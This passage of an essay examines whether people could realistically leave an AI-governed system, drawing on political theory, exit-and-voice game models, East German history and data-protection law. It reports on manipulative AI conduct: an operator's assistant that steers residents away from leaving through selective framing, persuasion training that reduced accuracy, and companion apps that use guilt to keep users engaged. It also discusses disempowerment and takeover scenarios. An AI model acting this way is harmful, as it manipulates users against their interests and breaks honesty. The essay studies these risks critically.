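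But software makes the boundary easy to move. A company that ties payments, medical records and door keys to one account can say that losing them is simply part of closing the account. We should ask whether the loss follows from the service ending or from a design the company could change without making the service worse for everyone else. Demanding that people lose nothing by leaving would go too far. In a passage Phillips quotes, the political theorist Jacob Levy argues that a culture people could leave without loss would not be a culture.

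### A test with seven conditions

Phillips finds four questions in this literature: whether people have anywhere to go, whether they have the minimum resources, whether the cost is too high, and whether they can even conceive of leaving. Dividing these further, and adding contact and return, gives a fuller test. A person has a realistic right to leave to the extent that:

1. she knows that alternatives exist and roughly what they are like;
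2. she is able to want one of them;
3. she has the money, documents and skills to go;
4. somewhere acceptable will take her;
5. nobody punishes her for going;
6. she can keep her ties with those who stay;
7. she can come back.

The words "to the extent that" matter, because Kukathas treats freedom as something people either have or lack. British courts once took a similar view of forced marriage. In 1971 an English court refused to annul the marriage of a seventeen-year-old Sikh girl because nobody had threatened her life, limb or liberty. In 1983 the Court of Appeal asked instead whether pressure of any kind had overcome the will of a nineteen-year-old who depended on her parents for money. A Scottish judge went further in 1993 and annulled the marriage of a man of thirty who lived apart from his family. His relatives had made him believe that his refusal to marry had caused his father's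 death. These cases were about consent, but freedom to leave seems to vary in the same way.

### Knowing about alternatives and wanting them

People cannot use a way out they have never heard of. Britain's Forced Marriage Unit therefore ran a helpline and helped write guidance for the teachers, police and social workers a frightened teenager might approach outside the family that was pressuring her. Online platforms already choose much of what people read, and AI assistants increasingly answer their questions. In a future AI-governed system, one assistant might be a resident's main source of information about life outside, while its operator lost money or power whenever someone left. The assistant could discourage leaving without lying, for example by mentioning failed settlements first or answering a question about emigrating with a list of forms. Residents would need at least one source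 that the operator did not control, and preferably some contact with people who had already left.

Knowledge helps little if people have learned not to want what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences and illustrated them with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Okin's "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" cites press interviews in which the wives of polygamous African immigrants in France described polygamy as barely tolerable in their home countries and unbearable in France. They already disliked it before they moved, but how much they would put up with depended on the alternatives around them. Critics have faulted Okin for relying on such material, so the case is a useful illustration of adaptive preferences but weak evidence of how common they are.

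Fagan describes a constraint deeper than adaptation. He distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain people: it can forbid an option, penalise it, or make it incompatible with who they think they are. He illustrates the third with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused Hindu wives in the Netherlands. Dutch law let them divorce, but they had grown up believing that a woman achieves maturity through marriage and that a wife must obey her husband. One of them compared her culture to blood running through every vein, yet she also criticised it sharply. Her case shows that people can see what has shaped them and still find it very hard to leave.

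Kukathas answers that people are free if they can act on their preferences, whatever those preferences are. A good reason for this view is that if outsiders may dismiss someone's contentment as false, they can overrule anybody. Phillips, who shares Okin's concern, warns governments against presuming that some cultural groups are less capable of autonomy than others.

Asking how a person came to want something would be safer than asking whether the want is sensible. We could ask whether she has met people who live differently, whether whoever shaped her wants gains if she stays, and whether she would object if she learned how they did it. A woman who had seen life outside an AI-governed town and preferred the town would pass this test, even if critics found her choice odd.

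AI can already change people's opinions in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models and measured how far their views moved. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

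The study suggests that an operator could deliberately make its assistant more persuasive, and that accuracy might suffer. But Hackenburg's participants had short, paid conversations and could go back to their usual newspapers and friends afterwards, so the study does not show that AI can make people content with a system they would otherwise reject. Someone who talked to such an assistant every day from childhood would be in a very different position, and nobody has evidence about such people yet.

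### Means and skills

A 1972 US Supreme Court ruling lets the Amish, a Christian farming people in North America, take their children out of school at fourteen. Young people who leave the community have no formal qualifications, but about a fifth leave anyway. Barry complained that one defender of the Amish treated this figure as high enough to show that leavers can survive outside, but also as low enough that nobody need worry about how well they are prepared. We can't tell from this rate alone how hard it is to leave, because we don't know how many of those who stay would like to go.

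Money and documents matter as much as schooling. When Phillips wrote, women whom British residents had brought into the country as wives generally had to wait at least two years for the right to stay, and they depended on their husbands to apply for it. Until they had it, they could not claim most public funds. *Group rights, gender justice, and women's self-help groups*, by Kabeer, Narain and colleagues, examines whether outside organisations could help women among the Gond, an indigenous community in India whose norms may deny women both a say in decisions and the resources to survive elsewhere. People who lack both cannot simply rely on having a say when leaving is too hard.

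People who rely on AI could lose skills they once had. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

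The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use the software or go without it. The centres also carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain some of the drop. A few months is also a short time. Even so, the result should worry anyone planning to leave an AI-governed system, because these doctors had learned their trade without AI, and a generation that trained with it throughout might never develop the skill.

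People who leave would not each need every skill. A community of 1,000 might manage with a few doctors, electricians and teachers, if some people kept practising these skills without the system's help. The community could also run its own AI, in which case the loss of human skill would matter less than who controlled that AI. Losing these skills is most dangerous for people who expect to live without AI or whose own AI fails.

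### Somewhere to go, and no penalty for going

Karl Marx noticed that a wage labourer can leave any particular employer but not employers as a class, since he has to sell his work to one of them. Phillips adds the example of anarchists, who can move to another country, but only to one that also has a government. Someone who objects to AI rule might be in the same position if every bank, hospital and neighbouring state bought its decisions from the same two or three firms. A customer whose new provider uses the same model as the old one has hardly left. Lazar's requirement that the alternative be reasonable applies here too.

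Even when people have somewhere to go, it may not suit them. Women's refuges in Britain mostly served mothers escaping violence, and a teenager avoiding a forced marriage could find them crowded and unfamiliar. The "lost boys" of the Texas sect, young men who left or were sent away by its leader, often struggled with unemployment and drugs. Ben-Porath concludes that governments should concentrate on what she calls entrance paths, which help adults who have left find work and take part in civic life. For people leaving an AI-governed system, such a path might include a paper identity document that outsiders accept, or an employer who doesn't ask what rating the system gave them.

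Barry would forbid a church to beat or bankrupt people who leave. Automated systems can also penalise people for leaving, but these penalties are harder to recognise as punishment because nobody intends them. HMRC, for example, stopped a family's Child Benefit after its data matching treated an airline booking as a sign of emigration. A future system might treat a large withdrawal of savings or a long gap in someone's records as evidence of fraud, and freeze their account a week before they planned to leave.

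A group may also refuse to accept that someone has left. Green cites *Thomas v. Norris* (1992), a Canadian case in which members of a Coast Salish community seized a man and put him through a spirit-dancing initiation against his will. They regarded him as one of their own, but he had little interest in the tradition. The court upheld his claim. If an AI system kept scoring people from their friends' data after they had closed their accounts, that would be a milder but related problem, and they might have no way of finding out.

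### Ties and the way back

The Forced Marriage Unit found that some of the young people it had moved to safe housing returned to their families out of loneliness. Some contacted the unit a second or third time, after their relatives had again started pressing them to marry. A formal right to leave, somewhere to live and official help were not enough to keep them away. Keeping ties with family may sometimes be dangerous, so it has to be the leaver's choice. For someone leaving a platform or an AI-governed town, keeping ties would mean being able to message, visit and pay the people who remain.

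Some people may be most attached to something that belongs to the system, such as an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

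That evidence concerns ending a chat, which is much less serious than leaving a service for good, but the same techniques would work against anyone who hesitated at the last step. A user could perhaps take a companion along if its memories could be moved to another provider whose model behaved similarly. The law on this kind of portability is patchy. Some users would feel that the copy was a stranger, and for them the loss would be close to what Barry calls an intrinsic cost, even though the firm had designed the attachment.

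Being able to return makes leaving less frightening and lets people find out what they want by trying. A family could spend two years in a settlement without AI and come home if a child fell ill. Barry's principles would let a church refuse to take a member back, because it may choose whom to associate with, but a state that refused its own citizens would leave them with no country. Some limits on return are fair, because otherwise people could live outside while young and healthy and come back whenever they needed expensive care, which those who stayed would have to pay for. A waiting period, or a contribution for the years away, would address this better than a ban. An AI-governed system should also be able to restore a returning person's records, if she wants them restored, so that she isn't treated with suspicion for having no history.

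### When nobody wants to go first

Everyone in a town might pass the test individually and still be stuck, because each person needs the others to leave too. Suppose 1,000 people live under an AI-governed system, and staying is worth 100 to each of them. Leaving is worth 40, plus 0.08 for each person who leaves, since a larger settlement has more trades, more friends and more people to share its costs. Someone who leaves alone gets about 40, but if all 1,000 leave, each gets 120.

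Leaving is as good as staying when 40 + 0.08*L* = 100, which gives *L* = 750. A resident who expects 600 to leave would get only 88 outside, so she stays. If everyone expects fewer than 750 to leave, nobody goes, even though all of them would be better off if they left together. A ruler might then cite the lack of departures as evidence that the residents were content.

If leaving also costs each person 10, perhaps in fees and lost records, the value of leaving falls to 30 + 0.08*L*. The threshold rises to 875 people, an increase of 12.5 for each unit of cost. At a cost of 20, all 1,000 would have to leave to break even. A cost that looks small beside what people stand to gain can therefore prevent a departure that everybody wants.

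Conditional pledges help people leave when they do not trust one another. Each resident signs a promise to leave if at least 800 sign. If fewer do, nobody moves and the signatories lose nothing. If exactly 800 sign and leave, each gets 104. The target needs a margin above 750 because some people will change their minds. If 60 of the 800 stayed behind, the other 740 would get 99.2 each and would slightly regret leaving. With the exit cost of 10, a target of 900 would give each leaver 102.

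The pledge depends on signing being safe. If the system can see the list and punishes the people on it, a cautious resident will let others sign and follow them out later. If enough people reason like this, the pledge fails. The names would have to stay secret until enough people had signed, which would be difficult in a town where AI read everyone's messages.

The operator could also defeat the pledge by paying enough residents to stay that fewer than 750 would leave. Paying 251 residents slightly more than 20 each would cost a little over 5,000. The other 749 would then get 99.92 outside, so they would stay without being paid. If the system could predict who was wavering, the operator could use its predictions to choose whom to pay.

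Interoperability, the ability of separate systems to work together, lowers the threshold. Suppose leavers can still trade and talk with those who stay, and get 0.04 from each of them, half as much as from a fellow leaver. Leaving is then worth 40 + 0.08*L* + 0.04(1,000 − *L*), which is 80 + 0.04*L*, and the threshold drops to 500. If they get three quarters as much, the first person to leave already breaks even.

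| Value of each stayer to a leaver, compared with a fellow leaver | Leavers needed, no exit cost | Leavers needed, exit cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 875 |
| Half | 500 | 750 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 500 |
| The same | 0 | 0 |

With full interoperability and no exit cost, anyone who leaves gets 120 whatever the others do, so no one needs a pledge. Pledges would still be useful where contact with those who stay is worth little, for example if the settlement is far away or the leavers want nothing to do with AI.

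The numbers are invented, and the example makes two large assumptions. The first is that departures do not hurt those who stay. If each departure took 0.02 from every remaining resident, the threshold would fall to 600, but once 600 people had left, the other 400 would have only 88 each. The second is that everyone would prefer to be outside together, which seems unlikely if the system runs a comfortable town.

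A discontented minority is more realistic. Suppose 200 residents object to AI rule so strongly that staying is worth only 45 to each of them. They would be better off leaving if at least 63 of them went, so they wouldn't need the majority to join them. Without interoperability, each would get 56 if all 200 left, which is more than they had but little more than half of what their neighbours get. If interoperability preserved half the value of their dealings with the town, each would get 88, and any one of them would be better off leaving even if nobody else did.

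## Would the power to leave restrain rulers who no longer need people's labour?

The operator in the town of 1,000 paid wavering residents to stay. It would do so only if it gained something from their presence, such as their work or their fees. The hope that exit will restrain rulers mostly rests on the same assumption. When people leave a ruler who treats them badly, the ruler loses what they contributed, and a ruler who foresees this loss may treat them better from the start.

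Something like this may have happened in seventeenth-century England, according to an account used in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017). Wealth was shifting from farmland, which the crown could easily count and tax, to wool, trade and finance, whose owners could hide or move their assets. Monarchs who needed money for wars could no longer simply take it, so they had to give these owners more say.

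The power to leave restrains rulers much less when they are glad to see people go. Hirschman described a "lazy monopolist", which benefits when its most demanding customers find an alternative and stop complaining. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, argue that online platforms can also profit from some departures. If a user quits one group on a platform in disgust, the company learns more about her tastes and can sell better-targeted advertising. The company would lose more if she left the platform altogether, but a few large companies dominate most kinds of online service.

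### East Germany

Hirschman's worry that people who leave weaken those who stay came partly from his own life. Heins (2020), in *Can refugee speak*, quotes him recalling that most young Jews, himself included, emigrated from Germany in the years after Hitler took power and left a severely weakened community behind. He suspected that repressed guilt lay behind his book, though he also thought that by then protest could have achieved nothing, no matter who stayed. Departures therefore weaken the voice of those who remain only where someone might have listened, and it is hard to see why anyone should have to stay for a protest that cannot succeed.

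Rulers can also get rid of critics on purpose. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* uses data from more than 20,000 pages of declassified East German emigration applications. Active opponents of the regime were more likely to get permission, but the state also punished them for applying. The punishment makes sense because, without it, people who merely wanted to leave would have taken up opposition to get permission. Pensioners were also more likely to be allowed out and professionals less likely, so the state tended to keep the people whose work it needed.

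This system broke down in 1989. East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, and the Berlin Wall had closed the main way out in 1961. In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a route to the West. People in Leipzig demonstrated every Monday from 25 September to 18 December. Lohmann, reviewing research on the protests, puts the peak turnout at more than 300,000, on 6 November. The Wall fell a few days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist. These events changed Hirschman's mind about exit and voice. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he concluded that flight and protest had together brought down the regime.

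In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, the sociologist Steven Pfaff argues that departures encouraged protest up to a point, because they showed everyone else how widespread the discontent was. Beyond that point, he argues, they weakened it, because people in a police state organise mainly through friends and colleagues they trust, and each departure removed one of these contacts. Pfaff first made the argument with Hyojoung Kim in 2003 and later developed it using research on Leipzig and the surrounding region of Saxony.

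This evidence comes from a single, unusual country. East Germans could leave for a larger, richer democracy next door that shared their language and treated them as citizens. Their government also badly needed their work. People leaving a future AI-governed order might have no such neighbour, and their rulers might have little use for them. Exit and voice were also less distinct than Hirschman's terms suggest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that under authoritarian rule leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people, so a large enough departure can itself be a protest.

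### A game between a citizen and a state

Clark and his colleagues turned Hirschman's scheme into a game that shows exactly when a threat to leave works. It begins after a state has taken something from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax or removing a right. The thing taken is worth 1, both to her and to the state. She can respond in three ways:

- She can leave. She then gets *E*, the value of her outside option, and the state keeps the 1.
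- She can stay and say nothing. She gets 0, and the state gets 1 + *L*, where *L* is what her staying is worth to it in work, taxes or political support.
- She can protest, which costs her *c*. If the state gives the benefit back, she gets 1 − *c* and the state gets *L*. If it ignores her, she must decide whether to leave, for *E* − *c*, or stay, for −*c*.

We solve the game by starting at the end. Suppose she has protested and the state has ignored her. She has already lost *c*, so she leaves if *E* is above 0 and stays otherwise. If she is going to stay, the state gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and *L* by giving way, so it ignores her however much it needs her. If she is going to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving way. It therefore gives way only if *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1.

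Suppose *E* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2. If *L* is 1.5, the state gives way to her protest because it would rather have 1.5 than 1. She gets 0.8, which is more than the 0.3 she would get by leaving. If *L* falls to 0.4, the state would rather keep the 1 and lose her. Protesting and then leaving would give her only 0.1, so she leaves at once and gets 0.3. Leaving is worth as much to her as before, but the threat of it no longer makes the state give way.

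| | The state needs her (*L* = 1.5) | The state does not need her (*L* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| She can leave (*E* = 0.3) | She protests and wins: she gets 0.8, the state 1.5 | She leaves: she gets 0.3, the state 1 |
| She cannot usefully leave (*E* = −0.3) | She stays silent: she gets 0, the state 2.5 | She stays silent: she gets 0, the state 1.4 |

In a longer version of the game, the state first decides whether to take the benefit. If it needs the citizen and knows she can leave, it doesn't take the benefit. The people with the most power over a government may therefore never have to protest, while people with none stay silent because protest would be wasted effort. This makes it hard to tell from outside how much a government depends on its citizens. Most observers thought the East German regime was fairly independent of its people until the border opened.

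Clark and colleagues also find that uncertainty can help people who can't leave. If the state can't tell who is able to leave, it may give way to everyone who protests, to avoid losing those it needs. A future AI system with data on people's savings, family ties and job prospects might be much better at identifying who can leave, and the state could then safely ignore protesters who can't.

The game lets the state take only everything or nothing. The result changes if the state can choose how much of the 1 to take. With *E* at 0.3, it can take 0.7 and leave her just as well off as she would be outside, so she has no reason to go. If *L* is 1.5, this gives the state 2.2, which is more than the 1.5 it gets by taking nothing. If *L* is 0.4, it gives the state 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it gets by taking everything and losing her. If *L* is 0.1, the state does better by taking everything and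 letting her go. She ends up with 0.3 in all three cases.

So an outside option can protect someone even from a state that has no use for her, but only up to the value of that option. Improving life outside would therefore help her more than any threat to leave. Life there would also have to be safe from the state, since a ruler who took the land or cut the power beyond the state's borders would lower *E* for everybody.

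### Can it help to have no way out?

The political scientist Leonard Schoppa thinks this approach overstates the influence of exit. The game assumes that citizens have already managed to organise, that each side knows the other's position, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, he argues that people are more likely to organise when they cannot escape. His example, borrowed from the political scientist Luis Medina, is a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. People can't live without water, and in the example they can't get it more cheaply elsewhere, so a large increase might make a quiet population rebel. A cautious dictator would double the price first and retreat if people began to organise. Their protest would influence him by giving him information he didn't have.

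Schoppa concludes that rulers respond well when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and worst in between. In between, leaving is too hard for most people, but some of those who would have organised them do leave. His curves illustrate the argument and are not based on measurements, and he asks for experiments to test it. East Germany fits only part of it. People there had almost no way out for 28 years and hardly protested, then took to the streets when a way opened. But Schoppa expects speaking out to work best in democracies, where protest is safer and governments want to be re-elected.

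His warning does apply to a right of exit that only some people can use. If 200 determined objectors left an AI-governed town of 1,000, the remaining residents would lose the neighbours most likely to challenge a bad decision. The objectors could reduce this loss by continuing to criticise the town from outside or by helping others to follow.

It is less clear that being trapped would still help people under a highly capable AI system. Its rulers could learn how badly people were faring from the system's records, without needing a protest to find out. They would also have less to fear from a revolt if machines did most of the policing.

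### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for this worry. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending amounts to about 70% of it. Governments provided schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and honest taxpayers.

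If AI could do nearly all this work more cheaply, much of the second reason would disappear, even without a coup or a sudden machine takeover. Firms could replace strikers with AI. Boycotts would matter less if households had little money to spend. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces might not face that risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares such governments to rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil and so have less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

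In the game, this lowers *L*. The other two numbers could also change to the citizen's disadvantage. Surveillance would raise the cost of protest, and AI firms might outbid people for land and energy, which would make life outside poorer. Protest could stop being worthwhile even before labour lost its value. If *c* rose to 0.8 while *L* stayed at 1.5, a successful protest would yield only 0.2, so a citizen who had lost the benefit would leave for 0.3, even though the state would have given way to a protest.

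East Germany let pensioners leave more readily than professionals. In a fully automated economy, most people of working age might be in the pensioners' position, free to leave because their rulers would lose little if they did. Some would cost more in services than they contributed, and a government might want them to leave.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose labour had no economic value. But it expects power to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials, and sees little reason why they too should lose control unless the AI systems pursued goals of their own. Someone who wanted to leave would have little to bargain with whether humans or AI systems were in control, though human rulers might at least be open to persuasion.

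### Taxes, votes and oil

In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) think that this argument underestimates democracy. Voters do not want to starve, they argue, so if AI displaced a large part of the workforce, most voters would want to tax its profits and share out the money. People who received enough of it would remain the economy's main customers, so firms would still have to make what these people wanted.

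Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, held that a rentier state lives mainly on income from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. In the typical Gulf case, the state owns the oil. If citizens owned the AI systems, a government that taxed the profits would still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can go on strike. Redistribution would spread this power by letting more people buy a share in AI. Goldstein and Salib recognise that politics could be very different if the government owned a single dominant AI.

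The history of oil gives them some support. Clark and his colleagues argue that income from natural resources makes a dictatorship less likely to become democratic, but need not destroy an existing democracy. Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States all had well-established democratic institutions before they had large oil revenues. By this reasoning, AI revenue would be more dangerous in a dictatorship than in a country with strong courts and elections. But oil never replaced most of the workforce in these countries, and their governments still needed people's work and taxes.

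The comparison with a strike is less convincing. A government can't easily force ideas out of a striking engineer, but it can seize a data centre whose owner has switched it off. Goldstein and Salib say that if one private company owned all the AI, a democratic majority could easily expropriate it. If governments can expropriate owners that easily, the owners' refusal to cooperate is a weak check on government, and ordinary people would depend on the vote for protection. Broad ownership would also do little for a single leaver's bargaining position. If she sold her shares in an AI company before she left, somebody else would own them and the company would produce as much as before.

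The dispute is largely about whether elections would keep their force once the government no longer needed most voters for anything else. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the government's incentives to weaken the institutions, while Goldstein and Salib expect the institutions to redirect those incentives. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) offers a relevant model, which divides society into workers and owners of capital. Automation raises the owners' share of income, which gives workers more reason to revolt. A government acting for the owners can either redistribute money to calm the workers or repress them. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation increases, but repression costs a fixed share of output. The government therefore moves towards repression as capital accumulates, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

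The model also covers a country that starts as a democracy, in which workers set taxes as high as they can. Let *R* be the share of output that repression costs, and *χ* the chance that a revolt succeeds despite it. Once the capital stock is large enough, the owners prefer a coup if the tax rate is above 1 − (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*). If *χ* is 0.1 and repression costs 30% of output, they tolerate taxes of up to 37%. If automated policing reduced that cost to 10%, they would tolerate only 19%. Goldstein and Salib count on high taxes on AI profits, so their remedy could give owners a reason to attack the institutions that deliver it.

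This result describes incentives and is not a forecast. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the owners can organise a coup together and that people cannot emigrate. Real owners might also fear that a repressive state would turn on them next. Goldstein and Salib note that new technology could give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, in which case leaders might have more to fear from a revolt.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human labour would become worthless. Even if AI were better at every task, people might earn good wages doing work left over when all available AI was in use elsewhere, or work that customers preferred a human to do. But wages could fall below what people need if AI competed with them for scarce energy or land. If Goldstein and Salib are right about wages, *L* would stay high enough that losing people would hurt rulers. They give no probability for this, however, and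 *Gradual Disempowerment* gives none for the opposite outcome.

### What could leavers still withhold?

Even a highly automated state would probably need some people, for example to repair power stations or make chips. Because *L* differs from one group to another, these workers could keep real power after most others had lost theirs. They might use it to help everyone, as a strong union sometimes helps its weaker members. But a government could also pay them well and ignore everyone else. Clark and his colleagues describe Mexico between 1876 and 1929, when governments looked after industries that relied on highly skilled people and preyed on the general population.

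A few people leaving with their data would hardly affect a firm that still had everyone else's. A mass departure might affect it, at least while the firm still needed new human writing, speech and behaviour to improve its models.

A boycott can put pressure on a company as long as customers have money of their own, but it puts much less pressure on a government that provides their money. If most households lived on a state income funded by taxes on AI, boycotting the state would amount to returning the money it had paid them, and the state could stop paying people who left.

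Votes give rulers a stronger reason to care about people, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a worker's. A group can also threaten to support another party without moving. But emigrants who lose their vote help the government they oppose. If 52% of voters oppose a government and a tenth of those opponents leave and lose the vote, opponents make up just under half of the remaining voters. Letting emigrants vote from abroad for some years would help, though people who stay might object to outsiders choosing their laws.

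People who leave can also deny a government the appearance of consent. This might matter to rulers who need allies abroad or loyal officials at home, and possibly to an AI system designed to govern only with people's agreement. A government with no such reason to care could claim that the discontented had left and everyone else was happy.

Land is different, because AI systems need sites for data centres and power plants, and people own many of them. But someone who emigrates has to leave her land behind. Her land gives her the most power if she keeps it and withdraws from the system without moving away, provided that a court or some other force stops the government from taking it.

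Rulers who need people's labour have a reason to take threats to leave seriously, but also a reason to stop people from leaving. East Germany's rulers built the Berlin Wall because they depended on their workers. A government that doesn't need its people loses little by letting them go. As AI takes over more work, the formal right to leave might therefore become easier to obtain but do less to improve life for those who stay.

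This suggests that people should bargain early. Clark and his colleagues explain that a ruler who needs people's cooperation may accept elections and limits on his power because people who expect him to need them less in future have no reason to trust a mere promise. Workers and taxpayers are in a similar position now. While governments and firms still depend on them, they could ask for land, savings that nobody can cancel when they leave, and legal guarantees that they can leave. Later, a government might have little to lose by breaking those guarantees.

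## What does the law let people refuse or take with them, and does it work?

Some laws already guarantee that people can leave. Lawmakers wrote most of them with border guards, banks or social networks in mind, so each one covers a single step of leaving, and few apply to every kind of ruler. For example, the right to leave a country binds states but not companies, while the right to obtain a copy of one's data applies mainly to companies.

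### Leaving a country

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to leave any country, including his own, and to return to his country". The Declaration is not a treaty, but a similar right in Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds more than 170 states. These states may restrict departures only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. A court may therefore keep the passport of someone awaiting trial.

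The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the covenant, interpreted the article broadly in 1999. It raised concerns about several obstacles to leaving, including passport fees far above the cost of issuing the document, demands for supporting statements from employers or relatives, and harassment of applicants. Software can make such controls very easy to use. Until 2019 Saudi women generally needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad, and a government app let men grant or cancel it from their phones.

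A state must normally let a dissenter leave and return, but neither document gives her a right to enter any other country. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Someone who simply objected to having an AI system assess her taxes would not qualify, though she might if her government jailed her for saying so. Citizens of EU countries, however, may live in any other member state if they work or can support themselves, though the EU's rules on AI and data would still apply there.

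The covenant also lacks a strong guarantor, because the committee can criticise a government that stops people from leaving but can't force it to let them go. East Germany ratified the covenant in the 1970s, and its border guards were still shooting people at the Berlin Wall in 1989.

### Refusing an automated decision

People who want to stay in their country without being governed by its software have narrower rights. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers both companies and public offices. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, for example by denying them a loan or a benefit.

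Under three exceptions, an organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the result. In the third, the authorising law must include suitable safeguards, but lawmakers have considerable freedom to choose them. A parliament could therefore automate welfare decisions by statute, and Article 22 alone might not entitle a claimant to have a person decide instead.

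Firms may also try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had nobody to question, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would deny having decided anything. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if the person affected never invokes it.

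In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would have let firms automate a decision needed for a contract even where a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

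Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decisions and offer human review. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The families who lost Child Benefit because of airline records would probably have gained little from either version, since HMRC staff were involved in the process.

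Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI, but not a right to have those decisions made without it. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims. People who think such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights may ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

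This right may have little effect for another year, because it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed to postpone those rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Parliament adopted its position on the change in June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

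California gives people a right to opt out of automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses already using such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. But a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, and some hiring and work-allocation tools are also exempt.

The Californian rules count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Australia's aged-care assessors would fail this test because they cannot replace the algorithm's answer. However, the rules bind only businesses, so a Californian pensioner with the same complaint about a state agency could not use them.

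Two Swiss cantons have gone further, in principle. Voters in Geneva in 2023 and Neuchâtel in 2024 added a right to "digital integrity" to their cantonal constitutions, with more than 90% in favour each time. It includes a right to an offline life, which is probably the closest current law comes to a right to deal with a government without software. The right mainly concerns cantonal and local offices, and its wording does not specify how many paper forms and staffed counters they must keep.

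Earlier versions of a Russian bill would have required organisations to serve customers without AI on request. Afisha Daily reported in March 2026 that the current draft no longer contained this right or any procedure for using it, though both would probably return. The government would decide which situations the right covered, and the planned start date was 1 September 2027.

The usefulness of these rights depends on how well the human alternative works. If an automated claim takes a minute and a manual one takes six months, a person who needs the money for rent will accept the automated one. Article 22 sets no general standard for how quick or cheap a human decision must be, so an organisation could leave the right intact and still make it very slow or expensive to use.

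### Changing provider

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive their data in a "structured, commonly used, and machine-readable format" and pass it to another organisation, such as a competitor, without hindrance (*Data Portability Revisited*, 2026). The first organisation must send the data directly where this is technically feasible. But firms have no general duty to build or maintain compatible systems, so they can often answer that a direct transfer is not feasible.

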